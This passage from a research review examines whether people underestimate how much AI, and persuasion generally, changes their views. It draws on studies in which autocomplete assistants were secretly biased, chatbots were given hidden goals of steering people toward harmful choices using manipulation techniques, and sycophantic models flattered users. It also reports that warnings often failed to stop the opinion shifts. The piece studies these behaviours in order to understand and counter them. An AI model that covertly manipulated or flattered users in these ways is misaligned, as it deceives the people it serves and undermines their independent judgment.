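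On this account, the gap should appear even when changing one's mind isn't embarrassing. It should also be wider for influences that feel like one's own reasoning than for obvious ones such as a sales pitch. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) hints at the first part of this process. Participants' moral views shifted after they talked to a persuasive chatbot, yet they rated it about as convincing as a neutral one. Someone who judges influence by how convincing the chatbot felt would have little reason to think it had affected them.

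The idea that people fail to notice how messages affect them is supported mostly by studies of bias, and the eight biases studied did not include being persuaded by a message. The idea also does not easily explain the advertising results. It implies that people should underrate the influence of charity appeals as well as soft-drink advertisements, but they say that appeals for good causes influence them more than they influence other people. Self-esteem explains this result better, while the difficulty of noticing influence better explains why people admit to procrastination, so neither explanation seems sufficient alone.

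### Confidence in spotting AI

A third explanation is specific to AI. People may think they can recognise AI content, that recognising it protects them, and that others are taken in. This would explain why Chen and Chiu found a wider gap among people with more knowledge of AI, stronger critical thinking and more confidence in their ability to verify information. It would also explain why the gap was narrower when the task was harder.

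Confidence in spotting AI is a poor guide to ability, at least without practice. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one written by a human and the other by GPT-4o. Participants had to pick the human passage and say how confident they were. One randomly chosen group learned after every pair whether they were right. The other group learned their results only at the end, and they made the most errors when they felt most confident. Feedback largely removed this problem and improved accuracy. Participants had started with mistaken ideas about AI writing, such as expecting its style to be rigid.

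People also express confidence that they can catch other problems with AI. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 96.4% of 303 participants reported moderate to very high confidence that they could identify risks in AI systems. The figure includes those who chose "moderate", so it doesn't mean that nearly everyone felt certain. It also concerns AI agents that carry out tasks, and a person might trust themselves to catch an agent's mistake but not to resist its arguments.

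People who can always spot AI content may still be persuaded by it. Spotting a deepfake should help, because a faked video of a politician taking a bribe is persuasive only if viewers think the bribe happened. But the reasons in an argument about rent control are just as good or bad whether an AI or a human gives them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasion between chatbots that identified themselves as AI and chatbots that claimed to be human, either immediately or five weeks later.

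Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for misleading text in two experiments with 1,223 people in total, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. A misleading AI-generated article influenced readers' reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to AI. Warning people about AI-generated information lowered their general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. People who distrust AI could therefore be wrong to think that their distrust protects them.

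Knowledge of AI can still help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played a language model being trained became less susceptible to persuasive AI. Their self-reported knowledge of AI did not explain the improvement, so the protection apparently did not come from feeling knowledgeable. Chen and Chiu likewise found that teaching people about AI misinformation narrowed the gap and improved detection, although people who already knew more about AI showed a wider gap. Lessons may show people how easily they could be fooled, while knowledge picked up elsewhere may mostly make them feel superior.

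These explanations predict different results when people know they are talking to a chatbot. If the gap comes from confidence in spotting AI, it should largely disappear, because there is nothing to spot. If it comes from self-esteem, it should be small when a survey asks whether a chatbot's evidence could change people's minds and large when it asks whether a chatbot could manipulate them. If people can't feel themselves being influenced, the gap should remain with both wordings. Researchers could test these predictions by randomly assigning the wording and asking each person about themselves and about others.

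## Whether people misjudge themselves or other people

A gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate others does not show whether either rating is wrong. Someone who thinks a chatbot would move them by 2 points and other people by 10 might be underestimating their own susceptibility, overestimating other people's, doing both, or judging both correctly. To find out, a researcher has to measure how far the chatbot moves people, in the same units as the ratings.

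Early studies compared perceived attitude change with measured change, but the two scales may not have had equivalent units. In 1991 the communication researcher Albert Gunther showed people a negative newspaper article about an American police chief and measured their attitude to the chief on a 19-point scale. On a separate 19-point scale, participants rated how much the article changed their own opinion and other people's. Ratings for self came closer to the measured change than ratings for others. Cohen and colleagues had used a very similar method in 1988 and found the opposite. Douglas and Sutton (2004) point out in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?* that a person who answers "+2" on a scale of perceived change may not mean two points on the attitude scale, so it is unclear what the difference between perceived and measured change means.

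### The Princess Diana experiment

Douglas and Sutton had people read a message, rate their agreement with some statements, and then rate how much they had agreed before reading it. The difference between the two ratings was the change they attributed to themselves, in the same units as the real change. They then estimated both ratings for other people.

*The hidden impact of conspiracy theories* (Douglas and Sutton, 2008) applied this method to 96 undergraduates at a British university, randomly assigned to two groups. The control group read nothing before rating five statements about the death of Princess Diana from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including that British intelligence had her assassinated and that she faked her own death. They also estimated how much their classmates would agree.

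The other group first read eight points suggesting that her death was not an accident, such as reports that witnesses heard a bang before the car crashed. They then rated the same statements four times, giving their own and their classmates' agreement, both at that point and before the reading.

| Average agreement (1 to 7) | Control group | Readers, "before reading" | Readers, now |
|---|---|---|---|
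| Own | 1.75 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Classmates' (estimated) | 2.15 | 2.42 | 3.13 |

The material raised readers' agreement by 0.93 points, from 1.75 to 2.68. Since the readers and their classmates came from the same student population, 0.93 is the best estimate of the correct figure for both. Readers reported a change of 0.15 in themselves, about a sixth of that figure, but attributed a change of 0.71, about three-quarters of it, to their classmates.

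In this experiment, the gap came mainly from people underestimating their own susceptibility. On average, the students did not claim complete immunity, since the 0.15 they admitted to was small but distinguishable from zero.

They made a different mistake about their classmates, overestimating their belief in the theories both before reading (2.42 estimated, 1.75 actual) and afterwards (3.13 estimated, 2.68 actual). The two overestimates were similar in size, so their estimate of how much their classmates' belief had changed was roughly right.

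### A misremembered starting point

The students failed to report 0.78 points of change, the difference between the starting point they remembered (2.53) and the control group's answers (1.75). The past view they reported was close to their present one. In the rent control example, someone who moved from 70 to 58 would similarly say that they had started at about 60.

The missing change will always show up there, because the design treats people's current ratings as accurate. "Misremembered" may also be the wrong word for some of the students. Few of them had probably considered whether business enemies of Diana's partner were behind the crash, so when asked what they used to think, they may have worked out an answer from what they thought now.

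Bem and McConnell had seen the same pattern decades earlier, in *Testing the self-perception explanation of dissonance phenomena* (1970). They used forced compliance, a method in which researchers get people to argue for a position they don't hold. People's own attitudes often move toward what they argued. When participants tried to recall their original attitudes, their answers correlated highly with their final attitudes. Bem and McConnell took this as evidence that people experience their old and new attitudes as the same. The order of the questions may have contributed, since people who have just stated one view may feel some pressure to give a matching answer next. Douglas and Sutton varied the order in the Diana experiment, but participants still gave both answers in one sitting.

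The blog post *Our Secret Attitude Changes* describes a more dramatic case involving bussing, the American policy of transporting children to other schools to reduce racial segregation. After a discussion changed their views, people who had supported bussing recalled having opposed it, and people who had opposed it recalled being much more favourable than they had been. Both groups remembered their original views less accurately than a control group that had no discussion, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result.

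Remembering one's earlier view may even prevent some of the change. Wixon and Laird (1976), in *Awareness and attitude change in the forced-compliance paradigm*, reminded 45 undergraduates of their original attitudes at different times. Those reminded before they had reached a conclusion about their present attitude did not change, while those reminded afterwards did. With so few participants this is only suggestive, but it would mean that losing track of an earlier view helps people change their minds, as well as making the change harder to notice.

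### How well the result holds up

In the Diana experiment, the baseline came from different people, so the students who read the material might already have believed the theories more. With 48 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.2 or 0.3, but 0.78 is too large to explain this way. The spread in the students' answers implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.1.

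Douglas and Sutton's three experiments from 2004 help to check the result. They used the same kind of seven-point scale:

| Participants in New Zealand | Message | Real change | Reported for self | Attributed to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 psychology students | Against gun control | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 87 psychology students | Fossil fuels are harmless | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 92 friends and relatives of students | Fossil fuels are harmful | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

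In the gun control experiment, Douglas and Sutton tested the same people twice, a week apart, so each person had their own baseline. But they had no control group, so the 0.45 could include change that would have happened anyway. They also asked what participants had thought "before reading the material". Some may have taken this to mean that same morning, a week after the first survey had got them thinking about guns.

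Both fossil fuel experiments had control groups but gave weaker evidence of misremembering. The remembered starting positions differed from the control group's answers by only 0.33 and 0.22 points, and either difference could be due to chance. The results of all four experiments are in the same direction, but most of the evidence comes from the gun control and Diana experiments.

The evidence that people judge *others* accurately is even weaker. It rests on the lack of a significant difference between the real change and the change attributed to others, and small samples often fail to reveal real differences. Douglas and Sutton's test statistics for the Diana experiment also appear to treat the 0.93 as exact, although it is an estimate from two groups of students. With that uncertainty included, the students could have underrated the effect on their classmates by about 0.6 points or overrated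 it by about 0.2. It is much safer to conclude that they underrated the effect on themselves.

The students may have remembered their earlier views well enough but not wanted to admit that a page of conspiracy theories had influenced them. The method makes this less likely, because nobody has to say "I was influenced". But participants who rate their current and past views side by side can see that a difference between the ratings implies they were.

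The last experiment in the table partly tests whether embarrassment causes the underreporting, since agreeing that fossil fuels do harm is less embarrassing than agreeing that they don't. Douglas and Sutton thought that people might exaggerate how much such a message had moved them, but participants reported only 0.35 of the 0.57 points. That is a larger share than in the other experiments, so embarrassment may explain some of the underreporting, but apparently not all of it. However, Douglas and Sutton did not check whether participants saw the message as desirable, and many of them already agreed with it strongly. A better test would pay people for correctly recalling an answer they gave earlier.

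These results may not carry over to the usual survey questions. In 2004, Douglas and Sutton also asked participants to rate directly how much the message would influence themselves and others. In one experiment, people who reported a larger gap between these two ratings also tended to report a larger gap between how much their own opinions and other people's had changed (a moderate correlation of 0.40), but in the other two experiments the correlation was close to zero. So the people who say in a survey that they are harder to influence than others are not necessarily the ones who misjudge how much their own opinions have changed.

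### The case that people overrate others' gullibility

Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, attribute the error to how people judge others. They surveyed about 600 people in Britain and the United States, and 77% thought that people in general were more vulnerable to misinformation than they were themselves, while 18% thought the reverse. On a seven-point scale of ability to identify false news, Americans gave themselves an average of 5.1, their friends and family 4.2 and people in general 3.3. The British ratings were nearly identical.

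Altay and Acerbi compared five possible reasons why so many people see misinformation as a serious danger, including dislike of new technology and the belief that the world is a dangerous place. The best predictor was the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others, with a correlation of about 0.3 in both countries. This came mostly from a low opinion of people in general. How people rated their friends and family made no clear difference.

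They give three reasons to think that this low opinion is at least partly wrong. People are good at identifying fake news in surveys, and are better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. They also mostly avoid sources they distrust, so they see little misinformation. And humans have mental defences against being misled, which lead even young children to reject information from incompetent or malicious sources. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier develops this last point in his book *Not Born Yesterday*. According to Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation*, the book's thesis is that people are not gullible by default. Altay goes further in PsyPost's *new research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research*, saying that people are often too stubborn to trust reliable sources.

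If this is right, people fear misinformation partly because they misjudge how easily other people are fooled. Someone can find it obvious that fake headlines fool millions of strangers without ever having met a person who was fooled by one.

The argument about avoiding bad sources seems the strongest, and it is consistent with the basic income experiment, in which many participants never encountered the covert message. But it explains little about what happens once someone is reading. The argument about mental defences is harder to reconcile with the conspiracy experiments, in which a chatbot that was allowed to lie persuaded people about as well as one arguing against the theory.

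The surveys cannot show that anyone was wrong, because Altay and Acerbi did not test whether participants could identify false news. They acknowledge that some participants who felt less vulnerable than others were right. Their five factors also explained only about 10% of the variation in how dangerous people thought misinformation was. Causation could partly run the other way, with people who already worry about misinformation concluding that others must be easy to fool.

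Lyons (2022), in *Why we should rethink the third-person effect*, compared people's beliefs with their performance. In three nationally representative American surveys with 10,004 respondents, 62% to 68% of those who rated themselves less susceptible to false news than others really were less susceptible than average. That is better than the roughly half expected from guessing, but about a third were still wrong.

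The two findings are compatible because Altay and Acerbi asked about telling false news from true, while Douglas and Sutton measured how much a one-sided text persuades its readers. A person could underestimate how well strangers spot fake headlines and still guess correctly how much an article would sway their classmates. The groups being judged also differ, since students know more about their classmates than about "people in general".

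The Diana results support part of Altay and Acerbi's case. The students overestimated how much their classmates believed the conspiracy theories, whether or not the students had read the material. But they were roughly right about how much their classmates' beliefs would change. Douglas and Sutton conclude that people sometimes misjudge themselves and sometimes misjudge others, and that researchers should expect this to depend on what people are judging.

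### What an average can prove

All of these experiments compare averages, which can hide who was wrong. Suppose 90 out of 100 people say a chatbot won't change their minds. All 100 then talk to it, and their opinions shift by 8 points on average compared with a control group. That average doesn't show which of the 90 were wrong.

If everyone moved 8 points, all 90 people who claimed immunity were wrong. But the average would be the same if 20 people moved 40 points each and the other 80 didn't move. Only 10 people never claimed immunity, so in that case between 10 and 20 of the 90 would be wrong, and at least 70 would be right.

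The minimum number of the 90 who were wrong depends on how far one person could plausibly move. For an average of 8, the 100 people must move 800 points in total. If nobody can move more than 50 points, the 10 who made no claim account for at most 500, so at least 6 of the others must have moved too. All 90 could have been right only if the 10 moved 80 points each, and hardly anyone changes their mind that much in one conversation. An average of 8 therefore almost certainly means that some of the 90 were wrong, but it doesn't show whether that was a handful or all of them.

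The same applies to the Diana experiment. The students underreported their change by 0.78 points on average, but some may have reported it accurately while others underreported it by much more. The standard deviation of their own ratings was 0.62 in the control group and 1.06 among those who read the material. If the material had moved everyone equally, the spread would have stayed about the same, so it probably moved some students much more than others. For example, if half of them moved by a little under 2 points and half didn't move, the spread would be roughly what Douglas and Sutton found.

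Studies of AI also suggest that people respond to it differently. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues had American voters discuss the presidential candidates with language models that had not been told to persuade them. Nearly 20% of those who initially supported Donald Trump reduced their support, and 24% of those who began neutral moved toward Joe Biden. Biden's supporters did not change significantly. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people's beliefs stayed the same in 22.1% of cases and moved away from the AI's position in 19.3%.

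The share of people whose answers changed doesn't show how many were influenced, because some answers change without any influence. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 30.1% of participants who reflected on a policy with an AI changed their rating on a seven-point scale, but so did 17.4% of the control group. More than half of the changes in the AI group might have happened anyway. People whose answers stayed the same aren't necessarily immune either. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that opinion ratings changed in about 37% of discussions with an AI, but people who gave the same number twice may have moved by less than one step on the scale.

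### The missing AI experiment

No published study of AI persuasion appears to have measured, in one experiment, how much people's attitudes changed, how much they remembered changing and how much they thought other people changed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* lists the outcomes researchers have used, including attitude change, policy support and intended behaviour. None requires participants to recall an earlier attitude or estimate the effect on other people.

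*First Impressions* (2026) comes closest to testing whether people misjudge themselves. Participants judged products using AI summaries and user reviews, then ranked how important each source had been to them. The researchers compared these rankings with how much each source had influenced participants' intention to buy. Participants picked the more influential source about 67% of the time. In 28% of cases they credited the reviews when the AI summary had influenced them more, and in only 5% did they make the opposite mistake. People thus seem to underrate AI's influence relative to that of other shoppers. The rankings don't show how much of the change in their intention to buy participants missed, or whether they would have judged another shopper more accurately.

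A full test would be easy to add to the large persuasion experiments, which already record opinions before and after a conversation and include a control group. At the end, researchers could ask participants to recall their first rating. They could also ask them to estimate the average participant's ratings at the start and at the end. Asking the control group the same questions would show how much people forget without being persuaded. The first rating would have to come several days before the conversation, as it did in the gun control experiment, because many people can remember a number they entered ten minutes earlier.

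## Whether people notice that AI has changed their view

Someone who forgets where they started won't see that their view has moved. But even a person with a perfect memory might not know what moved it. After arguing with a chatbot about rent control and going from 70 to 58, a person could fail to notice any of four things:

- the chatbot's bias (it mostly gave arguments against the cap)
- its aim (someone had instructed it to persuade them)
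- the change (their own view moved by 12 points)
- the cause (it moved because of the chatbot)

*Awareness of influence* means that people know their view has changed and what changed it. It does not include knowing that an AI is biased or is trying to persuade them, because those are facts about the AI and do not tell people what has happened to their own opinions. Participants in the American election experiment knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed their views. Someone may also credit a chatbot with changing their mind without noticing that it gave only one side. Researchers often describe participants as "unaware" without saying of what, so it matters what they asked in each study.

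### Writing with a biased assistant

Much of the evidence comes from studies of autocomplete tools, which suggest text as someone types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused. For one group, the researchers had secretly set the assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad.

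Afterwards, 45% of people who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one moved it by 0.19 in the other direction. Participants probably weren't just trying to please the researchers, since only about 14% guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions.

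Participants then rated their agreement with two statements. The first, "The writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced", concerns whether the suggestions were biased. The second, "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument", covers both whether participants' thinking changed and whether the assistant caused the change.

| | Assistant shared their opinion | Assistant opposed their opinion |
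|---|---|---|
| Noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant affected their argument | 34% | About 20% |

Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the side it was set to argue, yet more than half of the people whose opinion the model opposed called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. People were more likely to notice the bias when they disagreed with it, as we would expect if they treat their own view as neutral.

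The two columns are less distinct than they look, because Jakesch and colleagues sorted participants by asking them at the end what they had thought before writing. Random assignment should have left the groups with similar starting opinions, but the assistant shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people in the left-hand column may therefore have come to agree with the assistant while writing and then misremembered their earlier view, as the students in the Princess Diana experiment seem to have done.

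### Larger experiments, with warnings

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes this larger study as an extension of the project Jakesch began.

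In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another had autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which offered phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The final survey mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

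People who wrote with the biased autocomplete finished nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. One openly persuasive conversation moved people about as far on basic income (0.49 points), though the issues and samples differ. The autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments.

About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their views also moved toward the AI's position. Because they chose to refuse the suggestions, random assignment doesn't guarantee that they resembled the people who wrote alone. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, those who refused started out further than average from the AI's position, and comparing them with the people who wrote alone understates how far they moved.

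The second experiment had 1,097 participants, whose opinions the researchers had measured weeks earlier. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the tool continued the sentence with a constitutional argument against the death penalty. Participants moved from their earlier opinions toward the AI's side, while the control group did not shift.

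Roughly three-quarters of participants who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Dolan reports that most participants completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments. These questions closely resemble those from 2023. They ask about bias separately, but combine whether a participant's view changed with whether the assistant caused the change. Participants who denied the influence may therefore have thought their view had stayed the same or that it had changed for some other reason.

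Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to be harder to influence once they knew the assistant was biased, since similar warnings had worked against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in participants' views.

If the people warned beforehand took in the warning, ignorance of the bias can't explain why they were susceptible. A person can know that a tool favours one side and still like how its suggestion finishes their sentence. The warning may also have been too general, or people may have forgotten it by the time a suggestion appeared. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear alongside the suggestions. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in a chat in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Pointing out manipulative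 tactics as they occurred made participants see the advice as more biased and reduced the shift in belief by 78%.

Both autocomplete experiments measured opinions soon after people finished writing. Nobody knows whether the shift would last a month or build up over years of use.

### Coming to believe what one has written

Writing with autocomplete may have changed people's views more than reading the list did because it changed what they wrote. Arguing for a position can shift people's own attitudes toward it, as in the forced-compliance studies. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. Under self-perception theory, people work out what they think partly by looking at what they wrote, as an observer would. Under cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when their essay doesn't match their opinion, and changing the opinion removes the discomfort. Under biased scanning,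 writing for one side brings its arguments to mind, and they are still easy to recall during the survey.

All three would make the influence hard to notice. Someone who checks where their opinion came from will find an essay they remember writing.

The comparison with the list supports this idea, because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. But the groups differed in how they saw the arguments as well as in what they wrote. A list is easy to skim, while autocomplete suggests an argument that fits the writer's sentence each time they pause to think of something to say. This could make the same argument more persuasive even if the writer never used it.

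In the 2023 experiment, the influence was largest among people who often accepted suggestions. This is weaker support, since people who already leaned toward the assistant's side accepted more suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues also found that the assistant affected people's writing by about the same amount from the first sentence to the last. They argue that persuasion by new information would have built up gradually. But a single good argument in the first suggestion could also have had an immediate effect.

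The people who accepted no suggestions seem to contradict the idea, since their views shifted even though they used none of the AI's words in their essays. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile this finding with the idea. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, replaying each session on screen so that people could comment on particular moments. They also analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions.

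Participants said in interviews that much of the work of writing had become reading and judging suggestions. A suggestion often arrived before they had worked out their own ideas, and they then developed whatever it had raised. Consistent with this, a topic in the logs was much more likely to appear in the finished essay if the assistant had suggested something on it, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. Someone can therefore reject every suggestion and still write the AI's argument in their own words.

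The logs can't show how often this happened, because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed. A topic could appear in both the suggestions and the essay because the writer would have written about it anyway.

Bhat and colleagues also found that writers did not notice the AI's influence and felt fully in control because they could always edit the final text. Although they did control the text, they had much less control over which ideas came to them as they wrote. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three autocomplete studies, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

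The warnings' failure is easier to explain if the effect comes from arguments being easy to recall, because the arguments are in mind whether or not people are warned. If people instead infer their opinions from their essays, a warning should weaken the effect by giving them a reason to discount an argument that the biased tool suggested, unless they feel that they chose every word freely, as those in the interviews did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not design their experiments to separate these explanations. One way to test whether writing matters at all would be to show a second group the same suggestions, at the same moments, while they read someone else's essay. If this group's views shifted just as far, the idea that writing matters would be wrong.

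### Chatbots with hidden aims

A chatbot that gives advice can more easily serve a hidden goal than an autocomplete tool, which only finishes sentences. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

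One version of the chatbot was meant to help, another had a hidden goal of steering people toward a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation techniques. In emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative version, compared with 13% with the helpful one. In financial decisions, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative version, compared with 28% or 36% with the helpful one (the paper gives both figures).

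Between 76% and 87% of people who talked to a manipulative chatbot found it helpful. Sabour and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were largely unaware of its intentions. But people can find advice helpful and still suspect the adviser's motives, as customers often do with a good salesperson. What participants wrote in their open comments is better evidence:

| Share who mentioned signs of a hidden motive | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
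|---|---|---|
| Helpful chatbot | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden goal | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden goal and manipulation techniques | 28.9% | 9.7% |

The researchers hadn't asked about motives, so these figures leave out anyone who was suspicious but didn't say so. In financial decisions, the techniques seem to have made people more suspicious without leading more of them to switch to a harmful option. But the percentages imply groups of about 38 people, so the difference is between roughly 5 suspicious people and 11. If the difference is real, a manipulator who wants to avoid notice would do better to give slanted advice without the techniques.

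These answers are about the bias and the aim. The ratings measure how far each person's preferences moved, but not whether the person knew they had moved.

Recognising manipulation may not help people judge its effect on them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden harmful incentive, some had a hidden beneficial one, and some had neither. Beliefs moved by an average of 3.3 points out of 100, but individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points.

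The study's main results concern software that reads the conversations, not what participants noticed. The results from existing manipulation-detection tools were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models used to predict the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.4. So a reader who correctly identifies the manipulative parts of a full conversation still learns little about whether they worked. Likewise, users who spot a chatbot's flattery probably can't infer from this that they have resisted it.

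### Ratings of how convincing a chatbot was

Other studies infer what people noticed from how persuasive they found the AI. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. For four cases, they then talked with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and for four others, with one that kept to non-moral subjects. When the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later.

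The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where they tend to drift anyway, but the researchers say further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

The study also concludes that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the two chatbots about equally convincing and likeable. But rating a chatbot is different from reporting whether it changed your mind. A participant might know that a chatbot had argued for leniency and changed their mind, yet rate it no more convincing than the one they had enjoyed chatting with. With only 53 people, the study could also have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

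A larger experiment found a similar mismatch in spoken conversations. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) asked 616 British adults to rate feminism on a scale from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers told the model to maintain one position or the other, or gave it no position, and never told it to persuade anyone.

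Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the model was assigned that position and 0.38 points toward "too far" when it was assigned the opposite one. With no assigned position, the model still moved them 0.37 points toward "not far enough". In that case the model was biased but had not been given an aim, so a participant looking for a hidden agenda would not have found one.

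Participants rated all three versions of the model about equally persuasive, even though one moved opinions more than twice as far as the others. They gave higher ratings when the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them or avoided really challenging them, but sycophancy had no detectable link with how far their opinions moved. About nine in ten conversations were sycophantic, so this result depends on a comparison with the few that weren't. Participants also rated the conversation and not their own change of opinion, so the study shows only that finding the model persuasive is a poor guide to whether their opinions moved.

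The studies therefore provide evidence about different things:

| Study | What participants reported | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Whether suggestions were balanced; whether the assistant inspired or changed their thinking | Bias; change and cause together |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Much the same two questions | Bias; change and cause together |
| Bhat and colleagues | How they experienced writing with AI | Cause |
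| Sabour and colleagues | Helpfulness; unprompted suspicions | Bias and aim |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | How convincing and likeable each chatbot was | Cause, indirectly |
| Frantzi and colleagues | How persuasive the conversation was | Cause, indirectly |
| Shen and colleagues | Their beliefs before and after | None of the four directly |

The best evidence is on whether people notice that an AI is biased, because researchers created the bias themselves and so know the right answer. There is the least evidence on whether people notice the change in their own view, apart from noticing the bias.

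### Good reasons and honest denials

Suppose a chatbot's point about landlords changes someone's mind about rent control. When a researcher asks whether the chatbot influenced them, they say no, because it was the argument that persuaded them and they would have accepted it from anyone. They are answering truthfully, given what they take "influenced" to mean. Someone else might say no out of pride, because "influenced" sounds too much like "fooled".

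The wording of the 2023 question reduces this problem. People can say without embarrassment that an assistant "inspired" their thinking, yet most did not agree that it had.

People do report a change when the question is worded differently. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had 770 Italians talk to a language model once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Each time, participants used a slider to show how much the conversation had changed their views, and many answers fell between 60 and 90 out of 100. Yet participants mostly continued to rate their initial arguments as strong. They may have overstated the change, perhaps out of politeness, or picked up new ideas without giving up their original position. The study can't distinguish between these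 explanations because everyone talked to a model and nobody's opinion was measured separately.

An average shift also doesn't show that everyone who denied being influenced was wrong. In the 2023 experiment, the favourable assistant changed the share of people who thought social media was good for society by 10 percentage points, while between 20% and 34% of participants said that the assistant had affected their argument, so everyone whose answer changed could be among those who reported an effect.

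The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues could provide a better test, because the researchers knew each person's opinion beforehand. If the people who denied any influence moved toward the AI's side on average and the control group did not, at least some of the denials were wrong.

Pride matters less for the question about bias, since calling a tool one-sided doesn't reflect badly on the user. But the question combined "reasonable and balanced" in one item, so people who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided had no good way to say so. Some of the three-quarters who agreed may have held that view.

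Having good reasons for a new view also doesn't show what caused the change. The 2023 experiment randomly gave each person an assistant that presented arguments for or against social media. People in both groups could honestly say that good arguments had convinced them, but some would have reached a different view with the other assistant, so they would be wrong to think the assistant made no difference. In the 2026 study, people who only read the arguments in a list changed their views less, so the arguments were not the whole explanation there either.

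A fairer question would be whether the person thinks they would hold the same opinion if the AI had argued the other side. Someone who changed their mind for a good reason could answer "no" without feeling they were admitting a weakness.

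## What labels and warnings do to persuasion

Some people feel immune to AI persuasion because they expect to recognise AI messages. They assume that knowing a message comes from AI protects the reader. The same assumption is one argument for *source labels*, which are notices that AI produced a message. The European Union's AI Act requires these labels for some content.

The *persuasion knowledge model*, proposed by the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright in 1994, gives a reason to expect such protection. In this model, people reinterpret an attempt to influence them once they recognise the tactic behind it. A customer who realises that a shop assistant compliments everyone no longer takes the compliment as an opinion about their coat. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) explain in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that people may then become sceptical or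 end the conversation. A *forewarning*, a notice before a message that it may be biased or intended to persuade, can also lead people to prepare counterarguments. Some people resent the attempt itself as a threat to their freedom to hold an opinion, which psychologists call reactance.

A source label doesn't fit this theory well, because it identifies the author, not a tactic or an aim. It would protect only readers who treat AI authorship as a reason to be suspicious. Readers who think of AI as neutral might become less wary.

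### A label that made no difference

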